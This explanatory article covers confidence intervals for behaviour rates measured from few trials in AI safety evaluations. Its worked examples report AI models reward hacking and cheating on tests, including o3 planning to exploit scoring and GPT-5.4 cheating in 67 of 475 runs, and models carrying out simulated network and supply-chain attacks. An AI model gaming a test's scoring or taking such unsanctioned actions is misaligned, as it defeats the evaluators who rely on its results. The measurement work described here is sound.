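# Confidence intervals for rates estimated from few trials in AI safety experiments

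## What does a rate from a handful of seeded trials estimate?

Many experiments in AI safety measure how often an AI system does something its developers do not want, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a test. Researchers run the system several times and report the percentage of runs in which the behaviour occurs. They often do only a few runs, sometimes ten or fewer, because long runs are expensive and people often have to read the transcripts. With so few runs, a second batch could easily give a different percentage by chance. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that shows how large this chance variation is.

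A trial, or run, is one execution of the experiment. Its outcome is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. The scenario is the prompt or task used in the trial. In a typical case, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a programming task under five versions of the prompt, with 20 trials for each version (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). A trial counted as 1 if the model's first output described a plan to "reward hack", meaning to get a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of solving the task. In the version that presented the work as a contribution to research on Alzheimer's disease, 14 of the 20 trials counted as 1.

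The decision about what counts as a 1 can change the rate as much as chance does. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. This definition is fairly precise, but some cases are still hard to score. On one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, in the mistaken belief that the answers were available. METR counted these runs as reward hacking but added that it is unclear whether trying to read non-existent answers is cheating at all, so another team could score the same transcripts as 0.

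### The observed proportion and the true rate

Suppose a researcher writes 20 different scenarios, runs a model once in each, and sees the behaviour in 3 of them. The observed proportion is 3/20, or 15%, but the researcher wants to know the rate, written p, which is the probability that a trial of this kind shows the behaviour. Later sections return to these invented data as the 20-run example.

How far apart the two are likely to be depends on the variance of a single outcome. Let X be the outcome of one trial, so that X is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its average value is E[X] = p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, X² is always equal to X, and so E[X²] = p as well. The variance follows directly:

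Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

This is the Bernoulli variance. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Now let k be the number of 1s in n trials. If the trials are independent, their variances add, so k has variance np(1 − p). Dividing k by n divides the variance by n²:

Var(k/n) = p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

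The standard error is the typical distance between the observed proportion and the rate p. Since p is unknown, researchers usually substitute the observed proportion. For the 20-run example this gives √(0.15 × 0.85/20) = 0.080, or 8 percentage points, which is more than half of the observed 15%. METR's 14 of 20 has a standard error of about 10 points.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n. In AISI's study of cheating, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate is close to the one in the 20-run example, but its standard error is 1.6 percentage points if the runs were independent.

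### What the 95% refers to

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method that produced the interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage. With few trials, coverage can differ a good deal from 95%, so the choice of formula, which the next section covers, matters.

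A 95% confidence interval from 5% to 36% does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about which rates were plausible before the experiment. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, calls the distinction largely irrelevant for practical decisions and notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) that confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals typically converge for large data sets. With 10 or 20 trials, however, the starting assumption still has a visible effect on the Bayesian result.

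A more common misreading is to take the error bars on a chart for 95% intervals. Arawjo found that AI companies that draw error bars mostly extend them one standard error to each side, often without a label. Such bars have only about 68% coverage, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

A confidence interval, however wide, accounts only for chance. AISI used a language model to flag cheating in its transcripts, and because this monitor misses some cases, AISI presents its percentages as lower bounds. More runs would narrow the interval around such a percentage, but the monitor would still miss cases. METR reran prompts when OpenAI's systems flagged them as breaching usage policy. If those flags fell mostly on runs in which o3 was reward hacking, METR's published rates are too low.

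### What a seed fixes

Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Experimenters use these numbers for several purposes, so "we ran 20 seeds" means little unless they also say what the seeds controlled.

Most often, the seed controls which text is sampled. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and a sampler picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the picks are, and ranges from 0 to 2 in AISI's evaluation software. According to Aspose's documentation page *Seed*, the same prompt, model and settings produce the same output with the same seed. Trials that differ only in this seed estimate the rate for one model in one scenario.

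A seed can also fix the scenario. NVIDIA's *Random number generation reproducibility* lists the content and order of the prompts among the things a seed determines in a load-testing tool. When this seed varies, the rate across trials estimates an average over all the scenarios that the generator could produce. In some experiments, the scenario varies without anyone choosing to vary it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire test environment, so the tested model's surroundings could differ from one trial to the next.

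The true rate on a single task can be very different from the true rate over a suite of tasks. On three tasks of the same test suite, METR saw o3 reward hack in 6 of 24 runs, 12 of 28 and 21 of 21. Over the whole suite the figure was 39 of 128, about 30%, which is close to the 25% on the first of these tasks and far from the 100% on the third. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of variation by measuring how 12 features of the environment change the frequency of unsanctioned behaviour.

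When researchers train models themselves, the seed may fix a whole training run, typically by setting the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Running the same recipe with different seeds produces different models, whose rates may differ. If the claim is about the recipe ("training on this data makes models deceptive"), the quantity to estimate is the average rate over all the models the recipe could produce. A thousand trials of one trained model estimate that model's rate precisely but provide only one observation of the recipe.

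Some seeds affect only the statistical analysis, not the model's behaviour. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise scams, fixes the seed used to draw 10,000 random resamples of its results, so other people can reproduce the published intervals exactly.

A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it does not make the result typical. If a model cheats in a scenario with seed 42, a hundred more runs with seed 42 should show it cheating every time, and the researcher would still have only one observation. Estimating a rate requires different seeds. The numbers 1 to 20 work as well as any others, provided that nobody picked them for their results. Even with a fixed seed, performance measurements in NVIDIA's tool vary because network timing varies. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of work on the subject, lists hardware, the environment and the evaluation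 procedure as sources of variation besides text sampling, and criticises evaluators for treating language models as deterministic.

### One percentage, several target quantities

The second invented data set, the 60-run example, has 10 scenarios with 6 trials each. Every trial uses the same model, and the seed determines the sampled text.

| | 20-run example | 60-run example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 20 | 10 |
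| Trials per scenario | 1 | 6 |
| Trials with the behaviour | 3, in three different scenarios | 5 of 6 in one scenario, 4 of 6 in another, none in the other eight |
| Observed proportion | 3/20 = 15% | 9/60 = 15% |

Both experiments would appear in a summary as "15%". In the 60-run example, that number can be used to estimate how often the model shows the behaviour in these ten scenarios, or how often it would do so in new scenarios of the same kind. The second estimate is much less certain, because all nine cases come from two scenarios. If a fifth of all possible scenarios provoke the behaviour, a new random sample of ten would include none of these about 11% of the time, and four or more about 12% of the time. The data provide almost no information about other training runs of the same recipe, since only one model was tested. A later section covers whether the 60 trials can be treated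 as independent.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The 20-run example shows why the two need different calculations. If three of the scenarios always provoke the behaviour and the other seventeen never do, rerunning the same 20 scenarios will give 3 of 20 every time. If every scenario instead provokes it with probability 15%, the rate will vary between reruns with a standard error of 8 percentage points. One trial per scenario is not enough to tell these cases apart. For new scenarios drawn at random, however, the standard error is 8 points in both cases. This agrees with NIST's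 finding that the simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

Few tests meet the condition that their items be drawn at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% consisted entirely of whatever data were easy to get. Designers of safety tests also often look for scenarios that provoke bad behaviour, and AISI repeats the criticism that such searches leave it unclear how often the behaviour occurs "in the wild". A rate over hand-picked scenarios can still be a good estimate for those scenarios.

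### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. One completion is enough to show that the model can do it, but its success rate is much harder to determine. A true rate of 10% would produce three or more completions in ten attempts about 7% of the time, and a true rate of 60% would produce three or fewer about 5% of the time, so neither is easy to rule out.

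AISI gives no confidence interval for the 3 of 10. Its chart of completed steps has a shaded band from the worst run to the best. Adding runs can widen this band but never narrow it, whereas a confidence interval generally narrows with more runs, so the band can't be read as a confidence interval.

With ten attempts, one more success raises the rate by ten percentage points, as later results on the same simulation show. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put it at 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview reached 6 of 10. AISI considers this version stronger, and the better evidence for that is that it also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete. By December 2026, AISI had moved on to a harder simulation. GPT-6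 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Reporting a rate without an interval is normal practice in the field. Bean and colleagues filtered 46,114 conference articles published between 2018 and 2024 by keyword and an automated screen, then had 29 experts read those that remained. Of the 445 papers in the final set, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. This figure is inexact, since two reviewers coding the same papers reached only moderate agreement over all the questions. The review also covers benchmarks of what models can do, with alignment as the topic of 8.1%. A result reported without a test can still be correct, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that the 16% does not mean every reported difference is noise.

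Part of the reason may be a lack of advice for small experiments. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found almost no guidance on which interval to use below 100 test items. His software prints no statistics below 15 items, so it would print none for AISI's ten attempts. He says his simulations only loosely informed the cutoff, and usable intervals for ten trials do exist.

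Having few trials also affects figures that are not simple proportions. A starting pool is the finite set of runs, scenarios, records or labels that researchers draw once and then use to compute or build later results. Any chance error in that draw affects all of those results, however often the researchers repeat the later steps.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a security test for coding agents, has a pool of this kind with only four runs for each combination of task and software set-up. Its authors use these runs to calculate how often an attacker would succeed at least once in one, two, three or four tries. The calculation is exact for those four runs, but four new runs could give different answers. An attack that works 30% of the time fails all four runs in about 24% of such pools, and the authors warn that zero successes in four do not establish that an agent is safe.

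## Which interval formula based on the Bernoulli variance holds up with few trials?

The standard error of an observed proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the true rate p, which the researcher does not know. Every formula that turns this standard error into a 95% interval therefore needs a way to handle the unknown p. For most rates, the five formulas in common use give nearly the same limits when there are thousands of trials, but with 20 trials their limits can differ by several percentage points. With so few trials, the best-known formula, the Wald interval, can miss the true rate far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

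All five assume independent trials that share the same p. The 20-run example meets this condition if the researcher drew its 20 scenarios independently and at random. In that case, p is the rate over all scenarios of that kind.

### The Wald interval

Write p̂ for the observed proportion k/n. According to the central limit theorem, the average of a large number of independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution, so for large n the quantity

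(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The Wald interval replaces the unknown p under the square root with p̂. Rearranging then gives

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For the 20-run example this is 0.15 ± 0.156, or −0.6% to 30.6%. A rate can't be negative, but intervals that include impossible values are common in small experiments. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, point out that the interval extends below 0 or above 1 whenever p̂ or 1 − p̂ is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). With 20 trials, this happens for counts of 1 to 3 and 17 to 19. At 0 or 20 the interval instead shrinks to a single point, which the next section covers.

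Cutting the interval off at zero would hide the impossible values but would not fix the underlying fault, that the variance is estimated from the same few trials as the proportion. Suppose the true rate is 15% and the researcher sees the behaviour in only 1 of 20 trials. The observed proportion is then 5%, and the estimated standard error is 4.9 percentage points instead of 8.0. The interval is centred too low and is too short, so it ends at 14.6% and misses the true rate. It also misses when the researcher sees no cases, and together these two outcomes occur in 17.6% of such experiments.

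A count that is high by chance causes fewer misses, because the estimated standard error is then too large and the wide interval usually still includes the true rate. For uncommon behaviours, most of the Wald interval's misses therefore make the behaviour look rarer than it is, which is usually the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a remedy in 1927. It leaves p in the variance and tests every possible rate in turn: if the rate were p, would the observed proportion lie within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error for that p? The interval consists of all the rates that pass. With z = 1.96, the condition is

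(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0.

The left side is a quadratic that opens upwards, so the condition holds between its two roots. The usual formula for a quadratic's roots gives the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

In the 20-run example, z²/n is 0.192, so the condition becomes 1.192p² − 0.492p + 0.0225 ≤ 0, and the interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%. The interval extends much further above 15% than below it because the standard error grows as p approaches 50%. The standard error is 5.0 percentage points at the lower limit and 10.7 at the upper limit, whereas the Wald formula uses 8.0 in both directions.

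The midpoint of the Wilson interval is 20.6% instead of 15%. It equals (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), the proportion the researcher would get after adding about two imaginary trials with the behaviour and two without. These four extra trials shift the midpoint considerably when there are 20 real trials, but hardly at all when there are 1,000.

### Agresti-Coull, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull turned the idea of imaginary trials into a simpler formula in 1998. Their interval takes the Wilson midpoint, p̃ = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), and applies the Wald formula to it as if there had been n + z² trials:

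p̃ ± z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + z²)).

For the 20-run example, this gives 4.4% to 36.9%. Since z²/2 is 1.92, many people round it and add two cases and two non-cases, which turns 3 of 20 into 5 of 24 and gives 4.6% to 37.1%. The unrounded version has the same midpoint as the Wilson interval and is never shorter.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the normal distribution. The number of cases X in n independent trials follows the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each count. The lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would:

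P(X ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower limit, and P(X ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper limit.

For 3 of 20, the limits are 3.2% and 37.9%. Software usually computes these limits from beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

This construction guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate. The lower limit can exceed the true rate only if the observed count is so high that, at the true rate, the probability of a count at least that high is below 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit with low counts, so each limit is wrong in at most 2.5% of experiments. Because counts are whole numbers, these error probabilities are usually below 2.5%, so actual coverage is above 95% and the interval is longer than 95% coverage requires.

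The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its starting assumption about the rate, called the prior distribution, is Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), the inverse square root of the Bernoulli variance. Harold Jeffreys derived priors of this kind so that the conclusions would be the same whether the analyst works with the rate itself or with a transformation of it, such as the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, which is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n − k). The product is again a beta distribution:

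Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2).

The interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to its 97.5% point. For the 20-run example, the distribution is Beta(3.5, 17.5) and the interval is 4.4% to 34.9%. Its parameters are halfway between those of the two beta distributions that Clopper-Pearson uses. The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### Exact coverage with 20 trials

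Coverage with 20 trials can be computed exactly, without simulation, because only 21 counts are possible. For a given true rate, coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. The table gives the interval for the 20-run example and the exact coverage at three true rates.

| Method | Interval for 3 of 20 | Width in points | Coverage if p = 5% | Coverage if p = 15% | Coverage if p = 50% |
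|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.6% to 30.6% | 31 | 63.9% | 81.9% | 95.9% |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 36.0% | 31 | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Agresti-Coull | 4.4% to 36.9% | 32 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.2% to 37.9% | 35 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Jeffreys | 4.4% to 34.9% | 30 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 95.9% |

At a true rate of 50%, the choice of formula doesn't affect coverage, because all five intervals contain 50% only when the count is between 6 and 14. At a true rate of 5%, the Wald interval misses the true rate in more than a third of experiments, nearly always because the count is zero.

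The Wald and Wilson intervals for 3 of 20 are about equally long, so the Wald interval's main problem in this example is its position. Widening it at both ends would be a clumsy fix.

The Wilson interval's coverage is 92.5% because it just misses the true rate of 5% when there are three cases in 20 trials, which is a fairly ordinary result. The interval for that result starts at 5.2%. If its lower limit were a quarter of a percentage point lower, coverage would jump to 98.4%. All interval methods for counts have such jumps, because a small change in the true rate or the number of trials can change whether the interval for a given outcome includes the true rate.

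Lawrence Brown, Tony Cai and Anirban DasGupta made these jumps widely known in their 2001 paper *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. They showed that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic even for rates far from 0 and 1, and that it does not improve steadily with more trials. At a true rate of 50%, for example, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials but 90.4% with 18. The interval for 5 successes in 17 trials extends to 51.1% and so contains the true rate, but the interval for 5 in 18 ends at 48.5%. With 40 trials, coverage is still only 91.9%. Their results undermine the textbook rule that the Wald interval is safe above a fixed number of trials, such as 30. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples.

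### Simulations over many rates and sample sizes

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, measured coverage for samples of 10 to 250 and true proportions from 50% to 95%. The study concerns text classifiers, where the proportion of interest is usually a high success rate. Its results also apply to rare behaviours because all five formulas treat cases and non-cases symmetrically, so coverage is the same at a rate of 5% as at 95%.

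In Anglin's simulations, Wald coverage at a proportion of 95% was 66% with 20 trials (the exact value is 63.9%) and 40% with 10. Even for proportions between 50% and 70%, it was often around 92.5% with fewer than 50 trials. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target. It was lowest, at 89%, with 11 trials and a proportion of 95%, for the same reason as in the table above. When a behaviour with a true rate of 5% appears in 2 of 11 trials, the Wilson interval starts at 5.1%, so it just misses the true rate. Agresti-Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%. Anglin recommends that interval as the default for independent data, though she considers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable too.

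Anglin argues that samples of 10 or 20 matter even in a field that uses data sets of thousands, because the number of observations behind a percentage can be much smaller than the data set. For example, when we estimate the share of harmful messages that a filter catches, only the messages that really are harmful count as trials. If 15 of 2,000 messages are harmful, n is 15.

Arawjo tested more extreme rates, using twelve true rates from 2% to 98% and sample sizes up to 100 trials. He drew 2,000 samples for each combination. The results below show the average over all combinations, the worst single combination, and the average for 15 trials.

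| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average with 15 trials | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 20.2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 23.0 |

The Wald intervals are the shortest on average, but partly because many of them have zero width. Seven of Arawjo's twelve rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the Wald interval does worst, so its average coverage depends heavily on his choice of rates. He also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the complete benchmark as the true rate. Wald coverage with 15 trials was 85% on these real data, compared with 69% on the artificial data. The Wilson interval's coverage averaged 95.8% on the real data, almost the same as on the artificial data, so it depends much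 less on which rates are being estimated.

Even a good method gives an imprecise estimate from 20 trials. Anglin calculated that, for a rate of 15% or 85%, a 95% Agresti-Coull interval needs 51 trials to extend no more than 10 percentage points to either side, 199 trials for 5 points, and 786 for 2.5 points.

### Why Wald coverage fell to 25% at three runs

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) report the lowest headline coverage figure for the Wald interval in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They study AI agents that operate a phone through its screen, using a test suite of 15 realistic apps. Each task comes in many configurations, with different stored data, colour schemes and starting screens. They say three runs per configuration is typical in this field. In their simulation with three runs, the Wald interval covered the true success rate only 25% of the time, compared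 with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

This 25% depends on the mixture of true rates. In the real data from about 19,500 configurations, the agents failed every run in roughly 68% of configurations and succeeded in every run in roughly 32%. Three failures do not prove that the true success rate is zero, so D'Oro and colleagues drew a plausible true rate for each configuration from the Jeffreys distribution, Beta(k + 1/2, 3 − k + 1/2), where k is the number of successes in three runs. For a configuration with no successes, this is Beta(0.5, 3.5), which has a mean of 12.5% and puts most of its weight near zero. They then simulated new runs with these rates and computed the intervals.

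With three runs, the Wald interval has a width above zero only when the results are mixed (one or two successes). When all three runs agree, the interval is the single point 0% or 100%, which can't contain a rate strictly between them. Under the simulated rates, three new runs give a mixed result about 26% of the time. Wald coverage therefore can't be higher than about 26%, and a few of the intervals from mixed results also miss the true rate.

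Coverage with three runs is very different at other true rates. If every configuration had a true rate of 50%, the runs would include both successes and failures 75% of the time, and the Wald interval would contain the true rate in all of those cases. If the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, coverage would be about 50%. If the agents' true rates were exactly 0% and 100%, coverage would be 100%, because the zero-width intervals would always match the true rates.

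The real data contained almost no mixed results, while the simulation produces them in about a quarter of configurations, so the simulated rates are probably less extreme than the real ones. That makes 25% a poor estimate of how often the Wald interval fails on this test suite, although the mechanism behind the failures is real. Coverage is also a limited measure, because an interval of exactly 0% counts as a complete miss whether the true rate is 0.1% or 30%.

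The Wilson interval keeps its coverage at three runs by being very wide. For one success in three runs, it goes from 6% to 79%. This width is correct because three runs give little information about a single configuration, and an evaluator who needs more has to run it more often.

### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Much of the current practice in AI evaluation follows Miller (2024). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends that evaluators compute standard errors from the central limit theorem, print them in brackets under each score, and multiply them by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. For outcomes of 0 and 1, this is the Wald interval. The paper says the number of questions must be large but gives no minimum.

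Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should not use this method with fewer than a few hundred data points. Many newer tests have fewer than that because expert-written questions are expensive. Their examples include a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a collection of 75 machine-learning contests. On a test of tool use with 20 questions, the method produced intervals that went past 0% or 100%, or had zero width, for three of the six models they plotted.

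Bowyer and colleagues base their recommendation mainly on a simulation. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). For small data sets, the intervals from the central limit theorem fell well short of their stated coverage, and other methods achieved the same coverage with shorter intervals. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), both performed well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. For the 20-run example, the uniform prior gives an interval of 5.4% to 36.3%, very close to the Wilson interval.

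The simulation somewhat favours their Bayesian method, because a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction when the true rates come from the distribution used as the prior. The authors repeated the analysis with mismatched priors and report that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of intervals based on the central limit theorem. The Wilson interval's good result doesn't depend on a prior, and Anglin and Arawjo also found that it performed well with other sets of rates.

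The two sides agree more than the later paper's title suggests. Both want published results to include error bars routinely, and both warn that the simple formula fails when questions come in related groups, which a later section covers. Bowyer and colleagues accept using the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and Miller's condition rules out very small ones. His advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions has a different purpose and comes from calculating how many questions an evaluator needs to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% probability.

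The remaining disagreement is about which interval to use by default. Miller's choice has the advantage that standard errors are easy to combine, so a single framework covers grouped questions, comparisons between models and sample size planning. Bowyer and colleagues reply that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse for large samples, so evaluators lose nothing by using them everywhere. This reply is convincing for a single rate from independent trials, because the convenience of standard errors matters mostly for more complicated analyses.

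With one or two hundred trials, the Wald and Wilson intervals often differ little in practice. In one of Miller's examples, a fictional model scores about 84% on a programming test with 164 questions. For 137 correct answers, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. In AISI's study, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the limits of the two intervals differ by about 0.3 percentage points.

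A threshold of a few hundred trials is too low for rare behaviours. With a true rate of 1% and 500 trials, the Wald interval's coverage is only about 87%. With a true rate of 0.1%, even Miller's 1,000 trials would contain no cases 37% of the time, and the Wald interval would then have zero width. The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the expected numbers of cases and non-cases, so the total number of trials is a good guide only when neither is rare. Safety tests often look for rare behaviours, so a rule based on the total can mislead even in large experiments.

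An evaluator who prefers to publish a standard error can still avoid most of the problem by also publishing k and n. Any reader can then compute the other four intervals, which isn't possible from a rounded percentage and a standard error of zero alone.

### Guaranteed coverage or shorter intervals

With the Wald interval ruled out, the main choice is between Clopper-Pearson and methods such as Wilson and Jeffreys. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every rate, while the others have coverage close to 95% on average and produce shorter intervals. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative. Arawjo prefers Wilson to Jeffreys only because it is non-Bayesian, which keeps it consistent with the rest of his software.

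In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% longer than Wilson intervals. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, Clopper-Pearson would need roughly 20% more trials to match Wilson's width, or 24 instead of 20. Arawjo also scored each interval by its width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it missed the true rate, so lower scores are better. Jeffreys scored 0.239, Wilson 0.244, Clopper-Pearson 0.248 and Wald 0.441. By this measure the first three are nearly equal, and choosing among them matters far less than avoiding Wald.

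The argument for the guarantee is that an experiment on one model has one true rate. A method that covers 97.8% at some rates and 92.5% at others may average 95%, but if the model's true rate is 5%, its coverage is 92.5%. For a survey that reports hundreds of rates across many models, average coverage describes the whole collection well, and shorter intervals are worth having. The guarantee matters more when a decision, such as whether to release a model, depends on one interval.

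The direction of the errors also matters. In the 20-trial table, every Wilson miss at true rates of 5% and 15% happens because the lower limit is too high, so a claim that the true rate is at most the upper limit would still be correct. The Jeffreys interval can err in the other direction. At a true rate of 15%, 3.9% of experiments produce no cases, and the Jeffreys interval then ends at 11.7%, below the true rate. Clopper-Pearson puts the upper limit below the true rate in at most 2.5% of experiments, whatever the true rate, which makes it the safest of these methods for claims that a behaviour is rare.

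The Wilson interval needs more caution when it is used to claim that a rate is at least some value. AISI's 3 completed attacks in 10 attempts give a Wilson interval of 11% to 60% and a Clopper-Pearson interval of 7% to 65%. Only the Clopper-Pearson interval includes a true success rate of 10%. The Wilson interval excludes it because its normal approximation underestimates the probability of three or more completions at that rate, which is 7%. An evaluator who wants to claim a success rate above 10% should use the lower Clopper-Pearson limit, which is too low here to support the claim.

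## What can be concluded when no trial, or every trial, shows the behaviour?

The most common formulas for confidence intervals fail when no trial shows the behaviour, which is the result safety testers usually hope for. With 0 cases in 20 trials, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the behaviour has been proved never to occur. The bootstrap, which the next section covers, gives the same interval. Chang (2026) points out in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that a long enough run without cases can support the claim that a rate is below some small value, but no finite run can show that it is zero. A result with no cases is therefore useful for the upper limit it places on the rate.

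### The exact limit and the rule of three

If each trial independently shows the behaviour with probability p, all n trials are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The exact one-sided upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 20 trials shows the behaviour, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its rate is 13.9%.

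Taking logarithms gives a version that needs no calculator. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to a medical audience in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They concluded that recommending an operation based on one such series was premature or even irresponsible.

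The rule always gives a higher limit than the exact formula. The difference is negligible for 300 trials (1% against 0.994%), but for three trials the rule gives 100% and the exact formula 63%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 trials.

### Four upper limits for 0 of 20

Researchers who see 0 cases in 20 trials may report any of four upper limits, all described as "95%". The last column shows the probability of seeing 0 cases in 20 trials if the true rate were equal to the limit.

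| Method | Formula | Upper limit | Chance of 0 of 20 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Rule of three | 3/n | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Wilson | z²/(n + z²) | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| Exact, two-sided | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 16.8% | 2.5% |

Most of the spread comes from the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval. A two-sided interval reserves half of its 5% error allowance for lower limits that are too high. When no trial shows the behaviour, the lower limit is zero and can't be too high, but the upper limit must still follow the rule chosen before anyone saw the data. A researcher who planned a two-sided interval should keep it, because switching to the one-sided formula only when the count is zero raises the chance of an upper limit that is too low from at most 2.5% to as much as 5%.

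The Wilson limit is also two-sided, with z = 1.96. It is lower than the exact two-sided limit because the normal distribution is a poor approximation for such a small count. The error is worse in the one-sided version, with z = 1.645, which gives an upper limit of 11.9%. At that rate, 20 clean trials would occur 7.9% of the time, more than the intended 5%, so the exact formula is the better choice for a one-sided claim.

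*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a study of planning with simulators written as code, also reports a result of 0 out of 20. It calls such a result a "censored zero" and plots the Wilson upper limit instead of a point at zero. Any of the four limits in the table would be far more informative than 0% alone.

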